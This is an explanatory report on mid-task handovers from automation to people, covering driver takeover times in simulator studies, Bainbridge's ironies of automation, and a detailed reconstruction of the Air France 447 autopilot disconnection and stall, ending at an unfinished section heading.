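# Handing control from autonomous machines back to people in the middle of a task

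## What is a mid-task handover, and why is it hard?

In a handover, a machine passes control to a person while a task is still under way. For example, an autopilot disconnects in cruise and the pilots have to fly the aircraft by hand. A self-driving car comes to roadworks it cannot handle and the driver has to steer. A surgical robot stops partway through a procedure and the surgeon has to finish it. For the person, the same event is a takeover, which involves noticing that control is coming back, understanding the situation, and operating the controls.

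Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, were writing about mid-task handovers in aircraft and industrial plants by the 1970s, and later in cars and operating theatres. The problem is much the same in all of them. Machines tend to hand over control when conditions have become difficult, and the person who takes over has been watching, doing something else or losing practice.

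### A handover on a simulated motorway

In *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath timed the stages of a takeover with 60 drivers in a German driving simulator. The simulated car drove itself along an autobahn at 120 km/h. One group played Tetris on a tablet. The researchers chose the game because people find it hard to put down. Each time below is how long it took for 90 percent of that group to react.

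- 0 seconds: The car has detected a situation beyond its limits and gives a takeover request, the signal that a person must resume control. Red hands and a red steering wheel appear in the head-up display, with a warning sound.
- 3 to 4 seconds: The driver looks at the road.
- 6 to 7 seconds: The driver has hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals.
- 7 to 8 seconds: The driver switches off the automation with a lever or the brake. The time from the request to this first deliberate control input is the takeover time.
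- 10 seconds: If the driver has still not taken over, the car stops by itself.
- 12 to 15 seconds: The driver has glanced at a mirror and at the speedometer.

A time budget is the time from the takeover request until the machine's control ends or the hazard arrives. Here it was ten seconds. The fallback is what happens if the machine cannot continue and nobody takes over. Some of the drivers needed this car's fallback, a minimal risk manoeuvre, which automatically brings a vehicle to the safest state it can reach.

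The last entry in the timeline is a concern because many of the slower drivers had probably been in charge of the car for several seconds before they checked a mirror. At 120 km/h, a car travels about 33 metres every second. This reading calls for some caution, since the 90 percent marks come from separate curves and do not follow one individual, and a glance at a mirror shows only that the driver looked. But the test conditions were favourable, because the automation never missed a limit and the researchers had told the drivers that it never would.

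Regaining stable control is a further stage of the handover. Earlier research cited in *Getting the Driver back into the Loop* suggests that drivers can steady a vehicle within a few seconds in simple traffic, but that they make better decisions, such as whether to change lanes, when the handover is longer.

In those first seconds, the driver lacks situation awareness. The usual definition, from Endsley in 1988, has three levels: perceiving what is going on, understanding it, and foreseeing what comes next. A driver might see cones and a sign, understand that the lane is closing and that this is why the car is handing back control, and expect the lorry alongside to move over. Someone who lacks current knowledge of a process because they have not been controlling it is out of the loop.

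A person can act on the controls without any of this. In the experiment behind the UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025), 97 people took over a simulated car after two to four minutes of automated driving. Those with a mobile phone often kept using it as they began to drive, and their takeover times were shorter as a result. Participants rarely checked their mirrors. A quick takeover is therefore poor evidence of readiness, which is a person's ability to take over safely at a particular moment.

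### Planned, urgent, silent and unasked

The easiest handover is one that the machine can predict. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, defines a planned event as a point in the journey, such as the exit the driver intends to take. The car must request a handover, called a transition demand, early enough to stop before that point if the driver does not respond. The regulation also covers events that can be expected but whose timing is unknown, such as roadworks, bad weather and missing lane markings.

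Another event on the same list is a load falling from a truck, where the request may be urgent and leave less time than a person needs. On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at 116 km/h on a Chinese expressway while a driver-assistance function steered. According to the manufacturer's log, as reported by Carscoops, the car warned of an obstacle and began braking at 22:44:24. One second later the driver took control, steered 22 degrees to the left and applied 31 percent braking. After another second the driver had corrected slightly to the right and was braking at 38 percent. The car hit a concrete barrier at 97 km/h, according to company figures in TRT World's *China's Xiaomi SU7 EV crash under investigation as company shares data* (2025), and three people died.

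KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* reports that about two seconds passed between alert and impact, after eight minutes of smooth travel. In the German simulator, it took about 2.5 seconds for 90 percent of drivers to get their hands on the wheel, even when they had nothing to do but watch the road. If the log is right, the request came too late for almost anyone to take over.

In a silent failure the machine stops coping without warning, so the person gets no request to take over and no time budget. Wiener and Curry (1980) describe two cases in *Flight-Deck Automation*. In December 1972 the crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 near Miami were investigating why a landing-gear light had not come on. The autopilot, which was flying the aircraft at 2,000 feet, disengaged without anyone noticing, and the aircraft descended in a slow spiral into the Everglades. A chime sounded for the loss of altitude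 and a radar operator made an ambiguous enquiry, but the crew never realised they were descending. In the other case, a Boeing 707 cruising at 36,000 feet over the Atlantic lost 30,000 feet before its crew recovered control.

People also take control without a prompt from the machine. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) mentions an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. For cars, the United Nations rules use the term "system override" for a driver's input that takes priority while the automation is still active. A person who intervenes unprompted is less likely to be surprised, because they chose the moment. The greater danger is that they misjudge whether the machine was handling the task adequately.

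### Levels of automation

Engineers sort driving automation into six levels defined by the standards body SAE International. Surgical researchers adapted the idea for robots in 2017, and *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics* (Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues) explains the surgical version with examples.

| Level | Cars | Surgical robots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The driver does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or brief emergency help | The robot reproduces the surgeon's movements and decides nothing |
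| 1 | The system steers or controls speed, and the driver does the rest | The robot guides or constrains the surgeon's movements but never takes control |
| 2 | The system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road | The robot carries out one task in a sequence and cannot change the plan |
| 3 | The system drives under set conditions; the driver may attend to other things but must return on request | The robot adjusts an existing plan during the operation and selects the next task |
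| 4 | The system drives under set conditions and can reach a safe state without a driver | The robot makes a plan, carries it out and revises it |
| 5 | The system can do all driving | Full autonomy |

Driving and surgery use the same level numbers, but the levels mean different things. In driving, the step from Level 2 to Level 3 changes what the driver may look at. According to Louw and colleagues, Level 2 relieves the driver of control but not of supervision, and Level 3 relieves the driver of both. In surgery, the same step changes who adjusts the plan, and the definition does not free the surgeon to look away. A handover in the sense used here becomes possible in surgery at Level 2, the first level at which the robot carries out a task by itself.

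The Xiaomi case involved a driver-assistance system, and United Nations rules for such systems leave responsibility with the driver throughout. The takeover request matters most at Level 3, or conditional automation, where Mostafavi and colleagues describe a tension between letting drivers do something else and requiring them to stay ready to take back control within a limited time. At Level 4, safety no longer depends on a driver responding to a takeover request. The UN forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems in June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Under the underlying treaty, the regulation will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object (United Nations, 2026).

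### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic account of why takeovers go badly. She wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. The background was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. Strauch recalls in *Ironies of Automation*, a later tribute that borrows her title, that managers, designers and regulators responded to the accident by calling for the removal of human operators, and human error with them. Bainbridge thought this would not work. Designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave the operator with whatever they could not automate, which usually includes taking over in abnormal conditions.

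Her argument begins with manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. Manual skill fades without use, particularly the feel for how much to adjust and when, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may now control like a beginner. When the output swings, this operator also cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was wrong.

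Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when people rarely use it. Bainbridge gives the example of a school subject that someone passed an exam in and has not thought about since. Operators need their knowledge of the process to diagnose an unusual fault, because they have to work out a new strategy. She also doubted that classroom teaching could supply this knowledge, since people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. The first operators of automated plants had learned by controlling those plants manually, but their successors would not have that chance.

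Even a skilled and knowledgeable operator needs time to build a picture of the current state of the process. Besides readings, this picture includes predictions and decisions that the operator has already made and expects to use. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking control, to get the feel of what the process was doing. They did this even though they were in regular practice and starting an ordinary shift. An operator who has to act immediately after an automatic failure has minimal information to act on.

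Bainbridge argued that operators cannot keep their picture of the system up to date for long just by watching it. She cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

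If somebody needs to take over, something is probably wrong with the process already, and it will need unusual actions. The operator should therefore have more skill and a lighter workload than average at that moment, but automation has made the opposite likely. Bainbridge described this as a paradox in which automation leaves the operator with a job that only a person already controlling the process could do.

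This argument includes little measurement of its own. The half-hour limit comes from laboratory work, and she gives no data for the early arrivals in the control room. The lengths of time also won't apply to other machines. The Department for Transport's literature review cites an experiment in which people needed 7 to 20 seconds of video to reconstruct the layout of traffic on a three-lane road, and 20 seconds or more to judge the vehicles' relative speeds. That is far less than half an hour, though still longer than many drivers take to grab the wheel. The claim that monitoring is a worse position than controlling has some direct support. Strauch cites work by Wickens and Kessel in which operators detected system failures better when controlling manually than when monitoring automation.

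### Four tests of a graceful handover

Speed is a poor measure of a handover's success. A graceful handover must meet four conditions: the process stays within safe limits, the person knows that they have control, they understand the situation, and they can do what it requires. Real cases show that each condition can fail separately.

The SU7 driver knew who had control, but the car left safe limits within two seconds. The L-1011 was an airworthy aircraft on a clear night with a full crew, but nobody aboard knew that the autopilot had disengaged. In another accident that Wiener and Curry describe, the crew misunderstood what had happened. Soon after a twin-engined Nord 262 took off from Los Angeles, an automatic device wrongly detected a loss of power in the right engine and feathered its propeller, turning the blades so that they gave no thrust. The crew immediately shut down the left engine,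 the one still driving the aircraft, and the plane came down in the Pacific with loss of life. The operator whose adjustments made the plant oscillate fails the remaining test, because they may know what the process needs and still be unable to do it.

Engineers can do a lot to meet the first test, for example by using bumpless transfer, a switch between automatic and manual control that causes no jump in the command sent to the process. This gives the person no information, so the other tests still have to be met.

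"Graceful" also has an older, nearly opposite meaning in this field. Graceful degradation means that performance declines gradually instead of collapsing, and lists comparing people with machines used to count it as a human strength. Bainbridge warned against building it into automation, because gradual decline hides failure from whoever is supposed to notice it, and wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously". If a tank begins to leak, for example, a controller that keeps the level constant will open the inlet further, and the displayed level will not change until the inlet is fully open and the leak is beyond control. Wiener and Curry had already complained, somewhat sarcastically, about autopilots that failed "gracefully". The two ideas are compatible, and a system should keep the process smooth while making the failure obvious.

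### Faded, never learned, or out of the loop

A person may fail at a takeover because they have lost the skill, never had it, or have it but are out of the loop at that moment. Deskilling covers both losing a skill through disuse and never acquiring it because a machine does the work. Being out of the loop is different because it can happen to an expert in minutes.

In the German simulator study, the drivers had held a licence for 18 years on average, and each automated drive lasted about five minutes. That is too short a time to lose driving skill, so the delays that Kuehn and colleagues measured, up to five seconds compared with people driving manually, must come from being out of the loop. Wiener and Curry report something closer to fading skill. Instructors noticed weaker flying among pilots who used automatic equipment extensively, although in 1980 Wiener and Curry knew of no accident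 in which investigators had cited lost proficiency as a factor. Bainbridge worried most about operators who would never learn the skill at all, because they would arrive after automation and never control the plant by hand.

The distinction matters because each problem needs a different remedy. People whose skills have faded need practice, and people who never learned the skills need training from the beginning. Someone who is out of the loop, like a driver looking up from a game, needs time and information, including what is in the next lane. More than one of these problems can contribute to the same accident, as may have happened when Air France 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected.

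## What happens when an autopilot disconnects in flight?

When an autopilot disconnects in cruise, an alarm sounds and one of the pilots takes the stick. Often little else happens, because the aircraft was in steady flight and the crew can re-engage the autopilot once the cause has passed. On Air France 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009, a disconnection led within four and a half minutes to a crash that killed all 228 people on board. The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), from France's air accident investigators, the BEA, reconstructs the flight almost second by second using flight recorders recovered from the seabed nearly two years after the crash.

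### From cruise to stall

The flight carried three pilots so that each could rest. Shortly after 2:00 universal time, the captain left the cockpit for a break. A 32-year-old copilot with 2,936 flying hours was the pilot flying, which at this stage meant supervising the autopilot, and a 37-year-old copilot with 6,547 hours was monitoring. They were at 35,000 feet, crossing a belt of tropical storm clouds that the flying copilot had mentioned several times with some anxiety. At about 2:08 they turned 12 degrees left to avoid some of the weather and slowed down a little.

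Two minutes later, ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes an aircraft uses to measure its airspeed. The speed readings no longer agreed, and at 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected.

| Time after disconnection | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The flying copilot says "I have the controls" and pulls the stick back and to the left |
| 5 to 8 seconds | The stall warning sounds twice, briefly |
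| 11 seconds | The monitoring copilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand airspeed display is correct again after 29 seconds, and the aircraft has lost about 50 knots |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts again at about 37,500 feet and continues for 54 seconds |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

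A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. The airflow breaks away, lift drops, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The copilot flying the aircraft did the opposite, raising the nose from about 2.5 degrees in cruise to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute, which an airliner at that altitude can do only by losing speed. In less than a minute, the aircraft had left its flight envelope, the range of speeds, altitudes and angles in which it can fly safely. It rose to about 38,000 feet and then fell with its nose still up. From then on, every valid reading of the angle of attack was 35 degrees or more.

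The pilot took the controls almost immediately and announced that he had them, which makes this an excellent takeover by the measure that driving researchers use. He had no time budget, but he also had little to correct. The BEA simulated about the first 50 seconds without any pilot input and found that the aircraft would have rolled gradually, with only slight changes in pitch and altitude. The autopilot had not been masking a growing imbalance, as some autopilots do before they disconnect. A gust did tip the aircraft 8.4 degrees to the right in the first two seconds, so the pilot had to level the wings, but he did not need to pull the nose up.

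### What the crew took over

Each pilot had an airspeed display, and there was a standby instrument between them. The left-hand display was wrong for 29 seconds, the standby for 54, and the right-hand one, in front of the flying copilot, for up to 61. The right-hand display took longest partly because the monitoring copilot happened to switch it to a different data source just as the original one was about to recover. The blocked probes also made the displayed altitude drop by about 330 feet. The flying copilot may have seen this false loss of height and pulled back to correct it.

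The engines were producing too little thrust for level flight. The automatic thrust control had reduced power to slow the aircraft down, and when it disconnected, a function called thrust lock held the engines at 84 percent on the scale pilots use to set thrust. Level flight needed 95 percent. This was a bumpless transfer, but it preserved a setting that was meant to be temporary. The copilot who was flying corrected it after 18 seconds, when the aircraft was already climbing at 6,000 feet per minute.

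In normal operation, software on the A330 stops a pilot from pulling the aircraft into a stall. Without reliable airspeeds, the computers switched to alternate law, a reduced mode that lacks this protection. The stick now controlled roll directly, while pitch responded much as usual. The flying copilot moved the stick almost from stop to stop to level the wings, and these large inputs kept the aircraft rocking. He also lacked a cue from older aircraft, in which a pilot has to pull harder and harder to hold the nose up as the speed falls. In alternate law, the A330 could slow all the way to a stall without any extra pull.

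Another problem was the flight director, a pair of green bars on the main display that show the pilot which way to steer. The bars disappeared when the airspeed readings became inconsistent and came back several times without anyone switching them on. Twenty-one seconds after the disconnection, they returned with a target climb of 6,000 feet per minute, close to the aircraft's actual rate. When the long stall warning began, the target was a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. The correct response to the warning was to lower the nose, but the bars showed the pilot to raise it slightly. The BEA thought it likely that the flying copilot tried to follow the bars. The procedure for unreliable airspeed includes switching the bars off, but neither copilot asked for that procedure.

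The alarms did not help the pilots find it. A screen in the cockpit lists failures and usually suggests what to do about them. It showed that the automatic thrust and some protections had been lost, but not that the airspeeds disagreed. It also gave a maximum speed and no minimum, which could suggest that the danger was flying too fast. Meanwhile, an altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning. One of the pilots pressed a lit button that cancelled a different alert, while the button that would have silenced the altitude alert was next to it, unlit.

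The stall warning later became misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the warning stopped, although the aircraft was deep in a stall. Lowering the nose, which was the correct response, brought back the readings and the warning. At least twice, the copilot at the controls seems to have reacted to the warning by raising the nose again, which silenced it.

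Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. This autopilot did, with its own loud alarm, but the crew also needed to know why it had disconnected and what state the aircraft was in.

### Thirteen earlier failures

The BEA's human factors group asked whether another crew in the same situation would have responded in the same way. For evidence, the investigators obtained crew reports and recorded data from 13 earlier failures of the same kind, in which A330s and closely related A340s from five airlines lost their airspeed readings in cruise.

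| | Thirteen earlier events | Air France 447 |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Disconnected by itself every time | Disconnected by itself |
| Longest airspeed error | 3 minutes 20 seconds | About 1 minute before the stall |
| Stall warning | In nine events | Yes |
| Unreliable-airspeed procedure | No sign that any crew applied it | Not applied |
| Change of altitude | Within about 1,000 feet, apart from deliberate descents | Climbed about 3,000 feet, then fell into the sea |
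| Left the flight envelope | Never | In less than a minute |

Four of the 13 earlier crews did not identify the airspeed as unreliable, and none of them switched off the flight directors. The BEA also compared reports and statements from 17 similar events, two of which were among the 13. Crews had found the situation hard to analyse and rarely turned to the procedure. They noticed the stall warning but were surprised by it, and many thought it was inconsistent with what was happening. The investigators therefore expected that other crews might ignore a brief stall warning, as the crew of Air France 447 did.

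In the earlier incidents, the pilots flying gave priority to the flight path. They kept a normal cruise attitude or descended to gain some margin, and did not hold the nose up. These crews also misunderstood the failure, and at least one had wrong airspeeds for longer. But because they kept the aircraft steady, it stayed within safe limits while they worked out the problem.

Thirteen events are too few to show how rare a strong pull on the stick is, and the investigators had to leave out others because they lacked data. One omitted event closely resembled Air France 447. On a TAM A330 in November 2003, at least two probes iced up and both pilots pulled back when the autopilot disconnected, one of them as far as the stick would go. The nose reached 13 degrees up and the stall warning sounded several times. The crew responded by pushing the nose down hard. For four minutes the people on board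 went from almost twice their normal weight to being lifted from their seats, but the altitude varied by less than 600 feet. So the first reaction on Air France 447 was not unique, although it lasted unusually long.

The good outcomes also made the problem easy to underestimate. Air France had nine reports of unreliable airspeed between May 2008 and March 2009, and found six more cases in its flight data after the accident. In autumn 2008 it judged that such events did not immediately affect safety. Airbus had advised pilots to perform the procedure's emergency actions from memory only if safety was compromised, and it did not consider safety compromised in cruise. The airline, the manufacturer and the authorities concentrated on the probes, and the first batch of replacements reached Air France six days before the crash. All three relied on the procedure to cover the remaining risk, although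 crews were not using it.

### Startle and surprise

Psychologists distinguish between startle, a fast reflex to something sudden and intense such as a loud noise, and surprise, which happens when what someone finds doesn't match what they expected. Startle passes quickly, but surprise can last much longer because the person has to replace their picture of the situation with one that fits, and stress makes this harder. A disconnection alarm on a quiet night flight can produce both.

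The BEA attributed the excessive first pull on the stick to startle and a lack of practice in flying by hand at high altitude. Such a movement can be automatic. *Startle Effect* (Jackman, 2012) describes a later incident in which a gust set off the overspeed warning on an A340 flying from Caracas to Paris. The pilot who was supposed to be monitoring disconnected the autopilot and pulled the stick back for six seconds, as far as three-quarters of its travel. He said afterwards that he did not remember doing it.

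The flying copilot on Air France 447 kept the nose up for longer than a reflex would explain, and the investigators could not choose between several possible reasons. He may have been absorbed in levelling the wings, or had no attention left for the climb. He had wanted to climb out of the cloud before the autopilot disconnected, and may have carried on with that plan more or less consciously. He may also have thought the aircraft was going too fast. Almost a minute after the long stall warning began, he said that he had the impression of speed, reduced the engines to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes.

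Simulator experiments support the idea that surprise impairs skills that pilots can demonstrate when they know what is coming. In *The Effect of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) had 20 airline pilots practise recovering from a stall in predictable scenarios. Each pilot then recovered from a stall once when expecting it and once when taken by surprise. When surprised, they had significantly more difficulty following parts of the standard recovery procedure. They flew in a moving simulator that modelled how the aircraft behaves beyond the stall, according to *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*. Because the same pilots flew under both conditions, differences in ability between pilots are unlikely to explain the result.

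Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested the training of 18 active Boeing 747 pilots by giving them emergencies in a realistic simulator. The pilots responded well and in similar ways when an emergency came in the familiar form used in training. When the same kind of emergency came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied widely. The NASA presentation *Human Factors of Automation in the Airline Cockpit*, which cites the study, connects this result to airline practice, where crews rehearse each abnormal event using a single example.

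Both groups were small. People in a simulator also know that something is likely to go wrong and that they will survive it, so the effects of surprise could well be worse in a real flight. The experiments are also better evidence about recognising an emergency and carrying out a known response than about flying an aircraft that handles in an unfamiliar way.

Air France 447 involved a similar gap between training and reality. Both copilots had practised handling unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months, the flying copilot four months before the accident. But the exercise took place shortly after take-off, with the controls in their normal mode and no failure messages or alarms, and the pilots knew which failure was coming. Over the Atlantic, the same failure occurred at high altitude with numerous messages, and they did not connect it with what they had practised.

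### Calling back a resting pilot

The monitoring copilot began calling the captain about 45 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and the captain reached the cockpit a little over 50 seconds later. He had been away for less than ten minutes. If the copilots had called him immediately and he had taken as long to arrive, he would have walked in just after the long stall warning began.

By the time the captain arrived, the evidence was confusing. The aircraft was back at about 35,000 feet, close to the altitude at which he had left it, but it was falling fast with its nose up. The stall warning stopped within seconds of his return. The copilots told him that they had lost control and had tried everything, but he needed to know what had happened and in what order, and there was no time to ask. The BEA found that he, like the copilots, never identified the stall. It also found that by then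 even a determined crew who understood the situation might not have recovered the aircraft. His return is therefore a poor test of how useful a recalled pilot can be, though it does show that experience alone could not make up for having missed the previous 97 seconds.

The handover among the crew before the captain left also had weaknesses. He listened while the flying copilot briefed the other copilot on the turbulence, the route and the radio contacts, so the other copilot did receive the basic information. But the captain gave no instructions for crossing the storm belt and did not say in front of both copilots who was in charge. He had implicitly chosen the flying copilot, who had less than half the other's flying hours. Most captains at the airline rested at about that point in the flight, but waiting until after the storm belt would have delayed his break by only about 15 minutes.

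Manufacturers have since proposed relying much more on calling resting pilots back. In extended minimum-crew operations, as defined by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), one pilot is at the controls for long periods of the cruise while any others rest. *eMCO-SiPO Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes the industry's argument that today's cockpit automation is good enough to allow this. After a disconnection like the one on Air France 447, the pilot at the controls would have nobody else to read the messages or notice the climb.

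The resting pilot might also be asleep. Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025) identify sleep inertia, the impairment of thinking immediately after waking, as a potential hazard of these flights. A woken pilot has to deal with this as well as being out of the loop. The investigation did not show that sleep inertia affected the captain of Air France 447, but a pilot coming out of deep sleep could hardly be expected to do better with the same information.

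The agency's study ended in June 2025 and found that such flights could not currently be shown to be as safe as normal ones, according to African Pilot's *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that the comparison used current cockpits as its reference, and that EASA wants more research and new technology before it goes further. The finding is weaker than evidence of a particular increase in risk. Still, the timings from Air France 447 suggest what the new technology would have to achieve. A resting pilot can help with a decision that is minutes away, such as where to divert, but for anything faster the automation or the remaining pilot has to keep the aircraft safe until the resting pilot can help.

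### Did deskilling cause the crash?

The investigation of Air France 447 offers only limited support for the idea that the pilots had forgotten how to fly because a machine had been doing it for them. The BEA does not apportion blame, and the French criminal verdict of 2026 is a separate matter, but the investigators' findings let us compare fading skill with other explanations.

There were some signs that the pilots' flying skills had faded. An internal Air France safety report had found that the flying ability of some long-haul pilots was poor and that general aeronautical knowledge had declined. Long-haul work gives pilots few chances to practise, and the monitoring copilot had made only nine landings in 204 flying hours over the previous six months. His colleague's stick movements were rough. But nobody had previously measured how well either man could fly by hand at high altitude, so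 there is no baseline for showing a decline.

It is more likely that the two copilots had never learned to fly manually at high altitude. Neither had received any training in it, and they would not have picked it up at work, because airliners fly on autopilot there. Their stall exercises on the A320 had been at about 10,000 feet, where the margin before a stall is larger, and they had known that the stall was coming. Never acquiring a skill counts as deskilling too, but regulators and airlines had also chosen not to teach this one in a simulator. More hand-flying on ordinary approaches would have taught the copilots little of this skill. The BEA called for regular exercises in manual flying near the stall, including at high altitude.

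Pilots do learn to recognise a stall and lower the nose in their first hours of training, so that knowledge could have faded. *Human Factors of Automation in the Airline Cockpit* distinguishes hand-eye skills, which last well if a pilot once learned them thoroughly, from recalling procedures and reasoning through a problem, which need regular practice. The crew's greatest failure was of the second kind. They never said the word "stall", although a synthetic voice was repeating it.

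Misleading displays explain part of this, particularly why the crew did not recover, but they cannot easily explain why the climb began. The flight director bars were missing for nine of the first 12 seconds, when the flying copilot was already pulling back, and they indicated a rapid climb only after he had started one. The 13 earlier crews also had unreliable speed readings, flight directors that came and went, and in most cases stall warnings that they did not believe, so bad information alone cannot explain why only this flight crashed.

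The pilots missed their best chance to correct the climb because they coordinated poorly. About 20 seconds after the disconnection, the monitoring copilot noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to go down. He was right, but named no pitch angle or altitude to aim for. The flying copilot agreed and lowered the nose, though not enough to stop the climb, and the monitoring copilot went back to the failure messages. He could not easily see what his colleague was doing with the stick, because each pilot on an A330 has his own small stick at his side. When the monitoring copilot took control a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft was already in a stall, and the flying copilot took control back almost immediately without saying so.

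## How long does a driver need to take back a car?

In experiments, drivers usually make their first deliberate input two or three seconds after a takeover request if a hazard is close, and after about five seconds if nothing is urgent. Some take much longer, and even a quick driver may need another half minute before their steering is back to normal.

The investigators of Air France 447 had only 13 earlier events to compare it with. Driving researchers have far more data because they can put many people through the same simulated emergency. Real crashes are less reassuring than the simulator results, because many of the drivers hardly responded at all.

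### Inside a takeover experiment

*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical experiment. Fifty-seven drivers sat in a simulator at Delft University of Technology with a steering wheel, pedals and three screens, wearing glasses that recorded where they looked. The simulated car drove itself along a two-lane motorway with a 100 km/h limit while the driver watched a blue box move around. In the harder versions of this task, the driver also pressed a button whenever the box returned to where it had been one or two steps earlier.

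Between 30 and 60 seconds into each drive, three beeps sounded and a message appeared on the windscreen. There had been a crash ahead, and the car would reach it in seven seconds, or about 190 metres at the speed limit. The driver had to take control immediately, change lanes to get past, and then switch the automation back on. Each driver did this nine times, with different traffic levels and versions of the memory task.

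The seven seconds were the time budget. To measure the takeover time, researchers also need a rule for what counts as a deliberate input. They often wait until the driver has turned the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal past 10 percent of its travel. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found that some researchers stop timing earlier, when the driver puts a hand on the wheel or presses a button for manual driving. Takeover times from different laboratories are therefore not always comparable.

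Researchers also measure how well people drive after taking over. They record how hard the driver brakes or swerves, how much the car wanders in its lane, and the minimum time to collision, which is the fewest seconds the car ever was from an impact, assuming nobody changed speed or direction. In Delft, the drivers also reported how many seconds they would have liked to add or remove, and whether they had worried about an accident.

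The Delft team recorded 513 takeovers and analysed 466 of them. They left out 31 because of incomplete questionnaires or equipment faults. In the other 16, the driver had taken control before the request or had forgotten to press the button that switched to manual driving. A driver could easily forget this in a real car too.

### What 129 studies found

The usual starting point for takeover times is *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies with 4,556 participants, almost all of them in simulators. The studies yielded 520 average takeover times, one for each group or condition, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

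The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In an experiment near the bottom of the range, people braked for a conspicuous red stop sign after 0.87 seconds on average. In the experiment at the top, drivers had a 60-second countdown. Because the situations differ so much, an overall mean is a poor guide to any one of them, and comparisons within experiments are more useful.

| Comparison within the same experiment | Change in average takeover time |
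|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | 1.35 s slower |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no other task | 1.19 s slower |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
| A takeover request instead of none | 0.58 s faster |
| A request the driver could anticipate | 0.54 s faster |
| Other traffic instead of an empty road | 0.49 s slower |
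| Looking at something hands-free instead of no task | 0.29 s slower |

The figures for closed eyes, anticipation and traffic each come from five or fewer studies. The others come from more, but none from more than 17.

Zhang and colleagues also built a statistical model in which each factor multiplies the takeover time. In their baseline case, the driver is looking at a screen but holding nothing, hears the request, and has at most eight seconds before a collision. The model predicts an average of 2.15 seconds for this case. Holding a device multiplies that by 1.26, giving 2.71 seconds, and removing the urgency multiplies the baseline by 1.59, giving 3.43 seconds. With both changes the prediction is about 4.3 seconds, or about 5.2 if the driver must also consider other road users. The model assumes the factors do not interact, so the combined figures are less certain than the separate ones.

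Age had no consistent effect, although some studies compared people in their twenties with people around 70. Older drivers react more slowly in simple tests, but they may compensate by becoming less absorbed in other activities or by taking over when it is not strictly necessary. In one experiment listed in Liang and colleagues' review, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic, while older drivers took 2.41 and 3.41.

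#### Phones, magazines and free hands

What a driver is holding seems to affect takeover time more than what they are looking at. Shi and Bengler (2022), in *Overall Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities' Characteristics on Takeover Performance*, studied only Level 3 automation, where drivers are allowed to do other things. Having to put something away slowed takeovers by about 0.6 of a standard deviation, roughly twice the effect of a task being visual. The delay is partly physical. In an experiment cited by Zhang and colleagues, drivers took longer to move their arms from another task to the controls than to notice the request and think about it.

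Tests on real roads give similar results. In *The impact of Non-Driving Related Tasks on Take-over Performance*, Jarosch, Gold and colleagues describe a Wizard-of-Oz test, in which a hidden person drives while the participant believes the car is driving itself. In calm traffic, people playing Tetris on a mounted screen switched off the automation after 3.5 seconds on average, while people reading a printed magazine took 5.0 seconds. People feeling for a shape in a closed bag on the back seat took 5.1 seconds, mostly because they had to turn around first.

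Holding something delays steering more than braking, because the driver's feet are free. A driver holding a magazine might brake for a queue almost as quickly as one with empty hands, but be slower to steer around a broken-down car.

#### The first takeover

Drivers respond one second faster on their second takeover, so repeated takeovers make the averages look faster. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part under more than one condition. A car owner might receive a first urgent request after months of uneventful trips. For that owner, the first takeover in an experiment is probably a better guide than the average, even though the volunteer has usually just had a practice drive.

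#### When there is no request

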